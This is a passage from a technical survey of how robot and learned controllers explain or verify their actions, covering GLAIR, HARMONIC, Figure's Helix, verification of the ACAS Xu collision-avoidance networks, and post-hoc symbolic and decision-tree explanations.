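The routines that carry out the robot's basic acts also lie below the knowledge base, which contains nothing about how they work. Someone could ask the Nomad why it was driving to Bill, but not why it curved left on the way. Shapiro and Bona also left knowledge of larger ongoing actions for future work. One of their simulated agents turns around by turning right twice. Halfway through, its registers could show that it was turning right, but not that it was turning around. An observer might well ask about either the curve or the whole manoeuvre, but GLAIR can report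 directly only on acts between those two levels.

Shapiro and Ismail illustrate the robot's answers with conversations from a text simulation, which prints what the robot would see and do. The simulated robot has the same knowledge level as the physical one, so the conversations show how the registers work, but they do not measure how often the answers match the movements of real wheels and cameras. In the simulation, the software finds the right object every time.

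### The Khepera experiment: what a readable vocabulary can cost

GLAIR's programmers chose the symbols first and then connected them to the sensors. Kumar and Meeden's 1998 paper *A Hybrid Connectionist and BDI Architecture for Modeling Embedded Rational Agents* proposed the reverse order. A neural network would first learn to control the robot, and the designers would then derive symbols from what it had learned. The symbols would go to a SNePS-based belief-desire-intention reasoner, a program that represents what an agent believes, wants and plans to do.

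Their robot was a Khepera, a disc 55 millimetres across that weighed 70 grams. It had eight infrared sensors, which could detect obstacles about 3 to 4 centimetres away. Each of its two wheels had a speed setting from −10 (full reverse) to 10 (full forward). The robot had to drive around without hitting anything.

In SNePS this takes only three rules: if the left is blocked, turn right; if the right is blocked, turn left; if the front is clear, go straight. But a programmer has to decide what the words mean, and each decision rules out some ways of driving. "Blocked on the left" could mean that the left sensors are at their maximum, or only that they are above some threshold. "Turn left" could mean setting the wheels to −10 and 10, which spins the robot on the spot, or to 0 and 10, which swings it around its stationary left wheel.

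Kumar and Meeden therefore connected a recurrent neural network directly to the raw sensor readings and the motors. A recurrent network feeds part of its own activity back in at the next step, so earlier readings can affect what it does now. At each step the robot received a reward, the product of three scores between 0 and 1 for speed, driving straight and avoiding obstacles, so two good scores could not make up for a bad one. Three scores of 0.9 give a reward of 0.73, but if one of them falls to 0.1, the reward is only 0.08.

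The network learned to drive smoothly. In one solution, it began to react when one sensor had reached its maximum and another was starting to rise. It turned sharply for several steps, with the wheels at −9 and 9, and then curved gently at 8 and 9. Finally it drove straight at 9 and 9, with small corrections that depended on the width of the obstacle.

In a second set of experiments, the network received only two facts, whether the robot was blocked on the left and whether it was blocked on the right. It could choose only to turn left, turn right or go straight. It earned less reward overall and tended to get stuck.

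This vocabulary is easy to read but leaves out a great deal. Its two yes-or-no facts distinguish only four situations, far fewer than eight sensors can. If the wheel settings are whole numbers, there are 441 possible pairs (21 × 21), but the restricted network could use only three commands, and probably none was equivalent to the gentle curve at 8 and 9. The written rules also suggest that a robot could get stuck in a corner, turning right because its left is blocked, then detecting an obstacle on its right and turning back, over and over.

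The experiment shows that a readable vocabulary can reduce performance. Kumar and Meeden reported no reward totals, so the size of the loss is unknown. They restricted the inputs and outputs together, so either restriction could have caused it, and a different definition of "blocked" might have worked better. They called the findings preliminary.

Kumar and Meeden concluded that a network should first discover useful distinctions and then pass them to the reasoner. Meeden's earlier work gave some support for this. When she grouped similar patterns of activity inside her trained networks, the groups corresponded to different driving strategies, even ones that differed only slightly. She called these patterns protoplans. The next step was to translate protoplans into SNePS symbols automatically, but the two were still working on connecting the network to the reasoner when they wrote the paper.

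Without that translation, a knowledge base above the better network could easily produce wrong explanations. For example, a programmer might define "blocked on the left" as any left sensor at its maximum. The network doesn't turn the robot until a second sensor begins to rise, so the robot briefly drives straight on while its left is "blocked". When it does turn, the knowledge base would record "the left was blocked" as the reason, although that was already true while the robot was driving straight. The restricted network avoids this particular mismatch because "blocked" is one of its inputs, but it drives worse.

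### HARMONIC: a reasoner above behaviour trees

HARMONIC, a more recent architecture, has a lower layer that people can also read. Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues (2024) presented the first version, developed at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, in *HARMONIC*. Its upper layer adapts OntoAgent, a reasoning system with a world model of 9,000 concepts and a dictionary of about 25,000 senses of English words and phrases. OntoAgent interprets what people say, chooses goals and plans, and explains its decisions. Large language models have only limited roles in HARMONIC because its designers think the models cannot give the kind of explanations people give one another.

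The lower layer consists mainly of behaviour trees, which are branching control programs whose end points are conditions to check and actions to carry out. As *Reconfigurable Behavior Trees* (2020) explains, a regular signal called a tick travels from the root through the branches, from left to right. Each branch reports that it has succeeded, has failed or is still running. A common type of node, the fallback, moves on to the next branch only if the previous one has failed, so branches further to the left take priority.

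*HARMONIC* (Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues, 2025) puts collision avoidance on the far left of the behaviour tree. Branches for the robot's own needs come next, followed by commands from OntoAgent and then default behaviour such as random exploration. If a person steps in front of the robot, the avoidance branch starts running and the tick no longer reaches the commanded action. OntoAgent does not have to approve this, so the robot can react even during a slow inference.

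The layers communicate through an interface and a shared memory called a blackboard. When OntoAgent issues a command, such as to drop a key at a given position, the interface writes it to the blackboard. The behaviour tree turns the command into steps, including recognising the key and planning the arm's path. The sensors also write to the blackboard, and an attention program selects and packages some of these readings for OntoAgent.

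OntoAgent's report after an override depends on what this program sends up. Suppose the robot is bringing a mechanic a spare part when someone steps into its path, and it backs away for two seconds. The command on the blackboard is still to return to the mechanic. If OntoAgent receives only the robot's position and camera data, it could explain the movement as part of the delivery, which is still the plan but isn't why the robot backed away. It might instead infer from the camera data that the robot was avoiding someone, which is the right reason, but it would have no record that this was the cause.

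Oruganti's group describes OntoAgent as continuously monitoring the execution of its plans, but does not specify a message that identifies the branch in control. Such a message would be simple to add, since the tree could record the time, the active branch and the condition that activated it at each tick. OntoAgent could then answer "I backed away because someone was within half a metre", citing the condition that triggered the movement. This explanation would be faithful, because changing that condition in the tree would change the behaviour.

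Oruganti and colleagues go further and write that people can trace and formally verify every decision, down to individual motor commands. That is plausible for a tree's conditions and branches, but a branch can also hand control to a separate policy, which may be a neural network. The log would then show which policy took control and when, but not why the network moved the arm as it did.

The 2025 paper demonstrates HARMONIC in two scenarios. In one, a simulated ground vehicle and a drone look for a man's lost keys in an apartment. In the other, a robot helps a ship's mechanic with an overheating engine, both in simulation and with a physical robot arm on a table. OntoAgent searches its knowledge for causes of overheating and suggests a blocked pipe or a broken thermostat. When the mechanic asks for a new thermostat, the robot asks for the details it needs and goes to look for one.

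OntoAgent's reason is faithful for one decision in the search, which is whether to pick up an object. When the robot finds something like a thermostat, it stops and sends the object's features to OntoAgent, which compares them with the request. The robot picks the object up only if they match, so changing the features would change what it does. However, the robot read these features from QR codes on the objects, so the demonstration doesn't show whether it could recognise the right thermostat by sight.

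The evaluation was qualitative because Oruganti's group found few systems similar enough for a controlled comparison. They did not measure whether the robot's explanations matched its movements. They plan to compare the system with large neural models on invented information, efficiency and reliability, but these comparisons might not reveal a wrong explanation of an override.

A test for this would need to cause overrides deliberately. Suppose a robot always gives its current plan as the reason for its movement, and an override occurs in 5 of 100 deliveries. If someone asks for one explanation per delivery, during the override when there is one, 95 of the 100 answers will be right, but all 5 answers about overrides will be wrong. Blocking the robot's path in a random half of the deliveries would lower the score to about 50, and scoring the blocked deliveries separately would show that the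 robot explained none of the overrides correctly.

### Helix: how far a hand moves between two slow updates

Many newer robots also pair a slow component with a fast one, but use neural networks for both. The company Figure controls its humanoid robots with Helix, a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes in images and text and outputs actions. In the original version, described in Figure's *Helix*, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters interprets the scene and the instruction 7 to 9 times a second. A much smaller network, with 80 million parameters, sets the positions of the upper body, including the fingers, 200 times a second.

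The slow network sends the fast one a list of numbers called a latent vector, which represents what the robot should be doing. The fast network combines the latest vector with new camera images until the next vector arrives. Figure doesn't give a speed for the hands, so the last column of the table uses an assumed speed of half a metre per second, which is moderate for reaching.

| Updates per second from the slow network | Time between updates | Fast actions in that time | Distance the hand moves |
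|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 111 milliseconds | 22 | 5.6 cm |
| 7 | 143 milliseconds | 29 | 7.1 cm |

A hand can therefore travel about the width of a drinking glass between two updates. Each vector is also out of date when it arrives, because the slow network takes time to process the image it is based on. If the network takes a full 143 milliseconds per image and starts on the next one immediately, that image is up to 286 milliseconds old by the time a new vector replaces the current one. The fast network will have issued 57 actions since the camera took the image, and the hand may have moved 14 centimetres.

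Suppose someone slides a glass sideways while the robot is reaching for it. The fast network detects the new position and can redirect the hand. For a moment, however, an answer based on the slow network's last image would still give the old position, which is a failure of timing agreement. Figure trains the fast network with a similar delay, which helps the robot move well with an outdated vector but does not update the vector.

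A quarter of a second makes little difference to a question such as "what are you tidying?", but it can matter if the robot drops something. A glass can slip out of the fingers in 50 milliseconds, the time of 10 fast actions, and the whole slip can happen between two images that the slow network processes. The robot could then answer a question about it only from timestamped records of its sensor readings and actions.

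Logical inference can take much longer. Shapiro and Bona report that some reasoning tasks in SNePS took many seconds when the knowledge base held tens of thousands of terms. During five seconds of inference, a controller as fast as Helix would issue 1,000 actions. GLAIR records when things happen, but its clock moves forward only when the agent becomes aware of a new state. If the lower levels handled a slip without reporting it, the knowledge base would have no record of when it happened.

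Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a later version that controls the whole body and adds a third network. The new network handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second, beneath the one that runs 200 times a second. The company shows a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in four minutes, in a sequence of 61 actions. In that time the middle network sets the joints about 48,000 times, or nearly 800 times per action. An explanation in terms of those 61 actions could be accurate and still leave out almost everything the controller did.

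Unlike GLAIR and HARMONIC, Helix passes a latent vector between its layers that contains no words or logical statements. Figure trains the slow and fast networks together, so training shapes the vector to help the fast network choose good movements, whether or not a person could describe what the vector represents. The network therefore isn't limited to a small vocabulary like the one that held back the Khepera. But engineers have no symbol such as "blocked" to inspect, and a program that translated the vector into words would need its own test of faithfulness.

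Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, reports that Figure tested its newer Helix 2.5 in 30 homes where it had collected no training data. The robot tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels, and completed the whole task in 56% of attempts. Without its new pretraining, the same system completed it in 8%. These figures measure how often the robot completed its tasks, but not whether it could correctly explain the attempts that failed.

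## ACAS Xu: proving that a network obeys written rules

A program called a verifier can sometimes prove that a trained network obeys a rule such as "turn if another aircraft is close", even though an engineer cannot find that rule in the network's weights. The engineer writes the rule as a property, which specifies what the outputs must be for a given range of inputs, and the verifier searches for an input that breaks it. If the verifier can show that none exists, the property holds on every input in the range, including those nobody has tested. Much of the research on verifiers has used the networks of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions.

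### From a two-gigabyte table to 45 small networks

ACAS Xu tracks another aircraft, the intruder, and gives one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is needed. The other four are weak turns (1.5 degrees per second) and strong turns (3 degrees per second) to the left or right. The choice depends on seven inputs: the intruder's distance, direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

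The designers first computed the advice in advance and stored it in a table. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a version with 600 million scores, one for each advisory at each of 120 million combinations of inputs. It takes up more than 2 gigabytes, even after the designers shrank the original table by a factor of 180. Older aircraft computers would need a version under about 120 megabytes, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

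Julian and colleagues tried decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of threshold tests. The output of trees of up to 100 megabytes differed from the table's advisory in more than 6% of states. A neural network trained to imitate the table's scores needed only 2.4 megabytes, but a small error in a score can change which advisory ranks best. With ordinary training, the network matched the table's turning advisories in only 72–74% of states. Heavier penalties for errors that favoured the wrong advisory raised this to 90–94%.

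In millions of simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, so it is not always wrong when it disagrees with the table. Julian and colleagues attribute the better results to the network smoothing out jumps between neighbouring table entries.

To make the system faster, the designers replaced the single network with 45 smaller ones, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network takes the other five inputs and has 300 hidden units in six layers. It outputs five scores, and the lowest marks the best advisory. Together they take up less than 3 megabytes.

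### A property as a search problem

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten properties for these networks and built a verifier, also called Reluplex, to check them. Property 3 covers an intruder that is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. In that situation, the network must not advise "clear of conflict":

If 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then y_COC is not the lowest of the five scores.

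ρ is the distance to the intruder in feet. θ is the intruder's direction and ψ is its heading, both in radians relative to the aircraft's own heading. The two speeds are in feet per second, and y_COC is the score for "clear of conflict". A counterexample is an input that meets all the conditions but makes y_COC less than or equal to each of the other four scores.

All these conditions are linear, meaning that they only compare weighted sums. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, can quickly find values that satisfy a set of linear conditions or show that there are none. The hidden units are harder to handle because each is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs the sum of its weighted inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Once a verifier assumes that a unit is "on" (outputs the sum) or "off" (outputs zero), the unit becomes linear too. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations,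 or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a verifier cannot try them all.

No known method avoids this problem for every network. Katz and colleagues proved that checking such properties is NP-complete by turning 3SAT logic puzzles, which also underlie the limits on universal plans, into networks. Reluplex therefore delays splitting the problem into cases as long as possible.

### Verifying a network with two units

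Katz and colleagues give the example of a network with one input x and two hidden units. Unit A receives x, unit B receives −x, and the output y is the sum of their outputs. To check that y is below 0.5 whenever x is between 0 and 1, Reluplex looks for an x in that range with y at least 0.5. It sets every value to zero and then repairs one broken condition at a time.

| Repair | x | Into A | Out of A | Into B | Out of B | y | Condition still broken |
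|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y must be at least 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y must equal the sum of the two outputs |
| Raise A's output | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A's output must match its input |
| Raise A's input | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A's input must equal x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | B's input must equal −x |
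| Lower B's input | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | None |

The search ends with the counterexample x = 0.5, and Reluplex never had to assume that a unit was on or off.

Proving a true property may require such a split. An example is "if x is between −1 and 1, y is below 1.5". Each unit can output anything from 0 to 1, so bounding the units separately shows only that y is at most 2. Splitting on unit A proves the property. If A is on, x is at least 0, so B outputs 0 and y equals x, which is at most 1. If A is off, x is at most 0 and y equals −x, which is also at most 1. The property therefore holds for every x in the range.

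Splitting on A also determined what B did, so there were two cases to check instead of four. The same effect makes the ACAS Xu networks manageable. Reluplex splits on a unit only after repairing it five times, and Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units often determined what all the others did.

### What the verifiers found

In 2017, Reluplex took hours or days to check most of the properties, but current verifiers usually need seconds. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 pairings of an ACAS Xu network with a property, within a limit of 116 seconds per pairing. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47. The table compares the 2017 and 2026 results for the networks that Katz and colleagues tested, with the 2026 results matched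 to the properties in the order listed.

| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | Total time, 2017 | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear" scores at most 1500 | Holds on 41 networks, no answer on 4 | 110 hours | Holds on all 45 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" is never the worst advisory | Holds on 1, fails on 35 | 23 hours | Holds on 2, fails on 34 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear" | Holds on 42 | 8 hours | Same |
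| 4. Slower intruder ahead, flying away: never "clear" | Holds on 42 | 3 hours | Same |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | Holds on 1 | 5 hours | Same |
| 6. Intruder far away: "clear" | Holds on 1 | 50 hours | Same |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | No answer | Timed out | Fails |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | Fails on 1 | 11 hours | Same |
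| 9. Intruder near after "weak right": "strong left" | Holds on 1 | 28 hours | Same |
| 10. Distant intruder, in a different network from property 6: "clear" | Holds on 1 | 6 hours | Same |

For property 6, the verifier Vibecheck cut the time from 50 hours to 8.4 seconds on a machine with a graphics processor. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it came second in the competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, found a counterexample to property 7 in 0.37 seconds.

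A network can fail a property without being at fault. Katz and colleagues judged the failures of property 2 acceptable because the networks are biased towards repeating the previous advisory. After advising a turn, the networks may therefore rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. The failure of property 8 was a real fault. The network disagreed with the table on the counterexample input, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

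In 2017, Katz and colleagues left three networks out of their tests of properties 3 and 4. The 2026 competition included them, and all three failed both properties. These networks are for aircraft that will stay separated in altitude for about a minute or longer and have not been told to turn. "Clear of conflict" may therefore be good advice even if the intruder is straight ahead, but the written properties don't take altitude into account.

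The two sets of results also disagree about one network. Reluplex reported that property 2 failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested, but the newer tools found counterexamples for only 34 and proved that it held on the other two. Neither paper explains the difference. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex's rounded arithmetic could not guarantee correct answers.

### How large a network a verifier can handle

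An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN also proved all 18 properties set for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. These properties required the classification to stay the same when an image changed slightly, in some cases in one pixel and in others in every pixel.

A network's parameter count is only a rough guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved just 123 of 200 such properties for two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but elsewhere in the competition it gave ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The α,β-CROWN team, which designed this set, had also removed most of the false properties that could have exposed incorrect proofs.

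Verifiers can handle larger networks if their answers can be less complete. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents Scepter, a system that calculates bounds for networks with millions of units. Bounds alone can fail to prove a true property, as in the two-unit network, where they allowed y to reach 2.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends a related method to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. For 20 of 50 inputs, it certified that small changes to the numbers representing the text would not change the predicted next token. These certificates are weaker than proofs because they depend on a safety factor of 2, adopted after tests showed that some certificates made with a factor of 1.5 were wrong.

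### What a proved property leaves open

A proof establishes action agreement on every input the property covers, which no finite set of tests can do, but that range may be tiny. Property 5 applies only to distances between 250 and 400 feet, a narrow band of directions and an even narrower band of headings. By volume, it covers about six billionths of the input range in property 7, although close encounters matter far out of proportion to their share of that range.

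The proof also doesn't make the property a faithful reason for the action. If an operator asks why the aircraft turned right, property 5 can justify the turn, provided the intruder was within the range it covers. But Katz and colleagues wrote the property after the network was trained, so deleting or reversing it would not change any advisory. In a Rex circuit, by contrast, changing a rule and recompiling changes what the robot does.

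A proof about a network's output also does not always apply to the advice that the aircraft receives. Because sensors are imperfect, ACAS Xu considers several estimates of the situation and averages the scores, giving more weight to likelier estimates. The advisory with the lowest score is best. Suppose two estimates are equally likely. In the first, "clear of conflict" scores 2, left 1 and right 6. In the second, "clear of conflict" scores 2, left 6 and right 1. "Clear of conflict" is not the best advisory in either estimate, but it has the best average, at 2 compared with 3.5 for each turn.

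A network could therefore satisfy property 3 on every estimate while the complete system still advised "clear of conflict". Property 5 does not have this weakness, because if "strong right" has the lowest score on every estimate, it also has the lowest average.

Avoiding a collision takes a sequence of advisories, but each of the ten properties concerns only one moment. A network can therefore satisfy property 3 and still give its advice far too late. That property covers aircraft that are at most 1,800 feet apart and approaching each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they would meet in less than a second. Even an immediate strong turn would move an aircraft only about 22 feet sideways in that time.

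Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole encounters. They worked backwards from collisions to find earlier situations that could lead to them. To make this feasible, they rounded the aircraft's states to a grid. When they could not prove the rounded system safe, they refined the grid until they found encounters in which the original networks, without rounding, also led to collisions.

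This is consistent with Julian and colleagues' good simulation results. Simulations estimate how often collisions happen in a sample of encounters, while Bak and Tran searched for any encounter that ends in one. Their counterexamples show that collisions are possible, but not how common they would be.

Verifiers also check only the properties that people give them. The 2026 competition added 50 tests of ACAS Xu networks under the name "monotonic", and the networks failed every one. The organisers had not yet received a description of these tests, so it is unclear whether the failures affect safety. But nobody could have predicted the failures from the results for the original ten properties.

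### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most proofs treat a network's calculations as exact, but a computer rounds them. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. A computer using standard double precision and rounding down loses the 1 in the addition and gets 0. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 1. Two computers running the same network can therefore get different scores if they add the same numbers in a different order. If two advisories are almost tied, this can change which one scores best.

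Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding error can invalidate a proof in practice. They searched for inputs where rounding could change the result, and found some that violated properties a verifier had certified. They concluded that a verifier must either model the rounding accurately or allow for the largest error it could cause. For ACAS Xu, a verifier could allow for the error by proving that the gap between the best advisory's score and every other score is larger than the possible error.

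The competition's organisers check counterexamples by running the network on one fixed version of the software. This makes the check repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that in borderline cases the result may differ on other computers.

Verifiers can also have bugs. In the main part of the competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN was one of them, with one error in more than 3,000 answers. The organisers want every tool to eventually output its proof in a form that a separate program can check, so that engineers would not have to trust the verifier itself.

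## Montezuma's Revenge and Sokoban: symbolic answers built after training

People who see an agent take a roundabout route want to know why it ignored the obvious one. They ask in their own words, and rarely about the kind of property that a verifier checks. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for answering their questions when the agent's internal representations mean nothing to them. The method leaves the agent unchanged and, after training, builds a small symbolic model containing only what the answer requires.

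One example uses Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an explorer moves between platforms, ladders and deadly obstacles. The explorer has to get from the highest platform to a key. The agent's plan is to go down to the lowest level, jump over a skull and continue to the key, at a total cost of 20. A user asks why it doesn't walk left through the skull, or attack the skull instead of jumping. (The original game has no attack move, so the researchers added one.)

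The system first plays out each alternative in the agent's own model of the game, which may be a simulator. Walking left fails, and attacking works but brings the route's total cost above 20, so both are worse than the plan. The user might not be able to tell from a replay why the explorer couldn't walk left or why the attack had such a high cost.

### How sampling finds the missing condition

The user provides a list of concepts that might matter, such as "on a ladder", "holding the key" and "skull on the left". For each concept, the system trains a classifier, a program that learns from examples to detect whether the concept is true in a given game state. The system also uses the opposite of each concept, such as "no skull on the left".

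It then looks for a precondition, a fact that must be true for the move to work. Every concept that was absent when the move failed is a candidate. The system takes random walks from states along the two routes and tries the same move in the states it reaches. Whenever the move works, the system rules out any candidate that was absent, because the move evidently works without it.

Suppose the explorer fails to move left beside the skull, in a state where three concepts are false: "on the highest platform", "holding the key" and "no skull on the left". In one sampled state, the explorer moves left along the highest platform without the key, so holding the key is not a precondition. In another, it moves left on the lowest level with the skull behind it, so being on the highest platform is not a precondition either. Only "no skull on the left" remains, and the user learns that moving left failed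 because this precondition was false.

If the user's list contained nothing about skulls, enough sampling would normally rule out every candidate. The system would then report that the list is incomplete instead of offering the best available word. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest the system could highlight the important part of the screen and ask the user to name what is there.

To answer the question about attacking, the system finds, for each concept, the lowest cost of the action in any sampled state where the concept is true. Attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500, which makes the route worse than one costing 20. If no single concept accounts for the difference, the system tries pairs and then larger combinations. The minimum of 500 is only as reliable as the sample, since an attack might cost less in a state that the random walks never reached.

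Sreedharan and colleagues call the model behind these answers a local symbolic approximation. Write C(s) for the set of concepts that are true in state s, and T(s, a) for the state that results from taking action a there. A symbolic model is a local approximation for a region of states if every action a has a symbolic counterpart a′ that meets two conditions in every state s of the region:

- a′(C(s)) = C(T(s, a)). Describing the state and then applying the symbolic action gives the same result as taking the real action and then describing the new state.
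- a′ costs the same in C(s) as a costs in s.

The symbolic goal consists of the concepts that all goal states in the region share. For a finite region, some model of this kind always exists, because a programmer could invent a separate concept for every state, but such a model would be useless to a person. Whether the user's own words are enough remains uncertain in each case.

### Why a correct answer can have low confidence

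The classifiers for Montezuma's Revenge were right 99.72% of the time on average, but one error can eliminate the true precondition. In some runs this left no candidates. The system therefore keeps a probability for each candidate and drops a candidate only when its probability is very low.

Leaving aside the allowance for classifier errors, a concept that is a precondition is present every time the action works. A concept that isn't a precondition should be present only as often as it is in other states, a share p. Starting from even odds, n successes with the concept present each time raise the probability that it is a precondition to 1/(1 + pⁿ). For a concept that is true in half of all states, this probability reaches 99.9% after 10 successes. But if there is a skull on the left in only one state in 2,000, "no skull on the left" is true in 99.95% of states, and 100 successes raise the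 probability that it is a precondition only from 50% to 51%.

In tests, the system found the right precondition for three alternatives on the game's first screen, but gave it a probability of about 50% on average. For a fourth alternative, on another screen, it gave the right precondition a probability of 86%. Each candidate's probability does not take into account that sampling has eliminated the other candidates. Withholding every answer below 60% would have excluded three of the four correct answers.

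Sampling also cannot separate concepts that always occur together. In Sokoban, a player pushes a box to a target. Sreedharan and colleagues tested a version in which the player had to turn on a switch before pushing the box. The switch was a green cell that turned pink when on. If a user listed both "the switch is on" and "the cell is pink" as concepts, both would be true at every successful push. An experimenter would have to recolour the cell without changing the switch to find out which one mattered.

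### What the tests measured

The researchers tested the system on four failed moves in Montezuma's Revenge and three versions of Sokoban. In one Sokoban version, pushing with the switch off was impossible. In another, it had an action cost of 10 instead of 1, and in the third, pushing from certain cells had an action cost of 10. The researchers wrote the concepts for Montezuma's Revenge themselves, ten for each screen, and collected those for Sokoban from students who had played the game and weren't familiar with the research. The search found the right explanation in all seven cases. Every list contained the right concept, so these tests did not measure how reliably the system detects that a needed concept is missing.

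In a user study, 19 of 20 students preferred an explanation that named the missing precondition to one that only pointed out the failed move. The result for costs is less clear because the main text reports that 16 of 20 preferred the explanation with concepts to a plain list of costs, but the appendix gives 14. If the students had chosen at random, 14 or more would have picked the explanation with concepts nearly 6% of the time, so 14 would just miss the usual 5% threshold.

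Another study asked students to solve the Sokoban puzzle with the switch. When they tried to push the box too early, some read the missing precondition, and others saw a saliency map, an image that highlights the parts of the screen with the most influence on a trained network. The highlighted area included the switch. Students who read the precondition finished in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 for the others. The written precondition taught them a rule of the game faster, but the study did not ask them to predict what an agent would do.

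The method uses the rules of the game and the two routes, but never examines how the agent chose between them, so any agent with the same plan would get the same explanation. If a network has learned to jump at a certain spot on the lowest level whether or not a skull is there, the skull justifies the jump but didn't cause it. The Sokoban tests involved no agent's choice to explain, because the researchers produced both routes by playing the game themselves.

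Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the agent has a model of the task and uses it to make sound decisions. If an agent does compare routes by cost, the cost of attacking can be its reason for not attacking. A policy that maps each screen directly to a move makes no such comparison. The researchers acknowledge that explanations could lead people to place undeserved trust in an agent that doesn't follow its own model. They suggest that the answers could still serve as "preference accounts", which explain why one option is better than another, regardless of how the agent chose. Such accounts are useful to someone planning a route with the agent, especially as the agent can switch to the user's route if it turns out to be better.

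The agent's model may also be wrong about the world. The tests avoided this problem by using the game itself as the model, but with a learned model, "attacking costs at least 500" could be true in the model and false in the game. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that in science, too, learning what a model relies on does not establish that the phenomenon works that way.

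### VIPER: a tree that can replace the network

Another approach is to train a surrogate model, a simpler and more readable model that imitates the policy. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which fits a decision tree to a trained network so that a verifier could check the policy easily.

If a tree learns only from the network's own games, one small mistake can take it into a state the network never visited, where it has no examples to follow. VIPER therefore lets the tree play, records what the network would have done in each state the tree reached, and trains a new tree on all the examples so far. For the Atari game Pong, VIPER repeated this 80 times and kept the best tree.

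VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake would lose a lot of reward. The weight is the network's expected reward from that state minus its expected reward after the worst possible action. In Pong, the direction of the paddle matters much more when the ball is about to pass than when it has just bounced away.

Without such weights, counting how often a policy's actions match the expert's can favour the worse policy. Bastani and colleagues prove this with an example that is essentially a corridor. Suppose it extends 100 cells in each direction from the starting point. The expert walks left and turns off one cell before the end, where it collects the full reward. A policy that always goes left matches the expert in every cell but one, but it misses the turning and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees with the expert in every cell until the last, yet earns almost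 the full reward.

On Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that won every point, as the network did. The tree had an easier task, since it received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle while the network worked from the screen image. An older method without the weights needed 7,967 nodes to play as well. A tree with three nodes was enough to balance a pole on a moving cart. For a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes earned a reward of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

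A tree could score perfectly and still behave differently from its network. In a simplified version of Pong, a tree with 31 nodes played 50 games without losing. A solver then found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The network did not have this fault, so using the tree to explain the network would have wrongly suggested that it did. The researchers repaired the tree by adding one node at the top, and proved that the repaired version never loses. The proof does not cover the network, but that doesn't matter if the tree plays instead, because the tests along the tree's path then produce each action.

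### High agreement with poor play, and the reverse

Researchers usually measure how well a surrogate describes a network by its fidelity, the share of decisions in which both choose the same action. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) reports 97.9% fidelity for decision trees in simulated teams of five to seven drones. Those trees used features that the researchers had designed, such as the distance to the nearest target, and fidelity was 78.2% with only the raw observations. Even at 97.9%, a drone that makes 200 decisions on a mission would choose a different action from its tree about four times.

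The smaller trees had about 1,800 branching points, too many for anyone to take in at once, but a depth of only 15, so explaining one decision takes at most 15 tests. Farooq and Iqbal verified 16 of 18 properties on a model built from the trees, including a collision probability of 0.3%, below their limit of 1%. When they then simulated the original networks, the results differed by less than 0.6 percentage points. This is good evidence about typical missions, but it is weaker than the proofs for ACAS Xu, which covered every input in a range and applied to the networks themselves.

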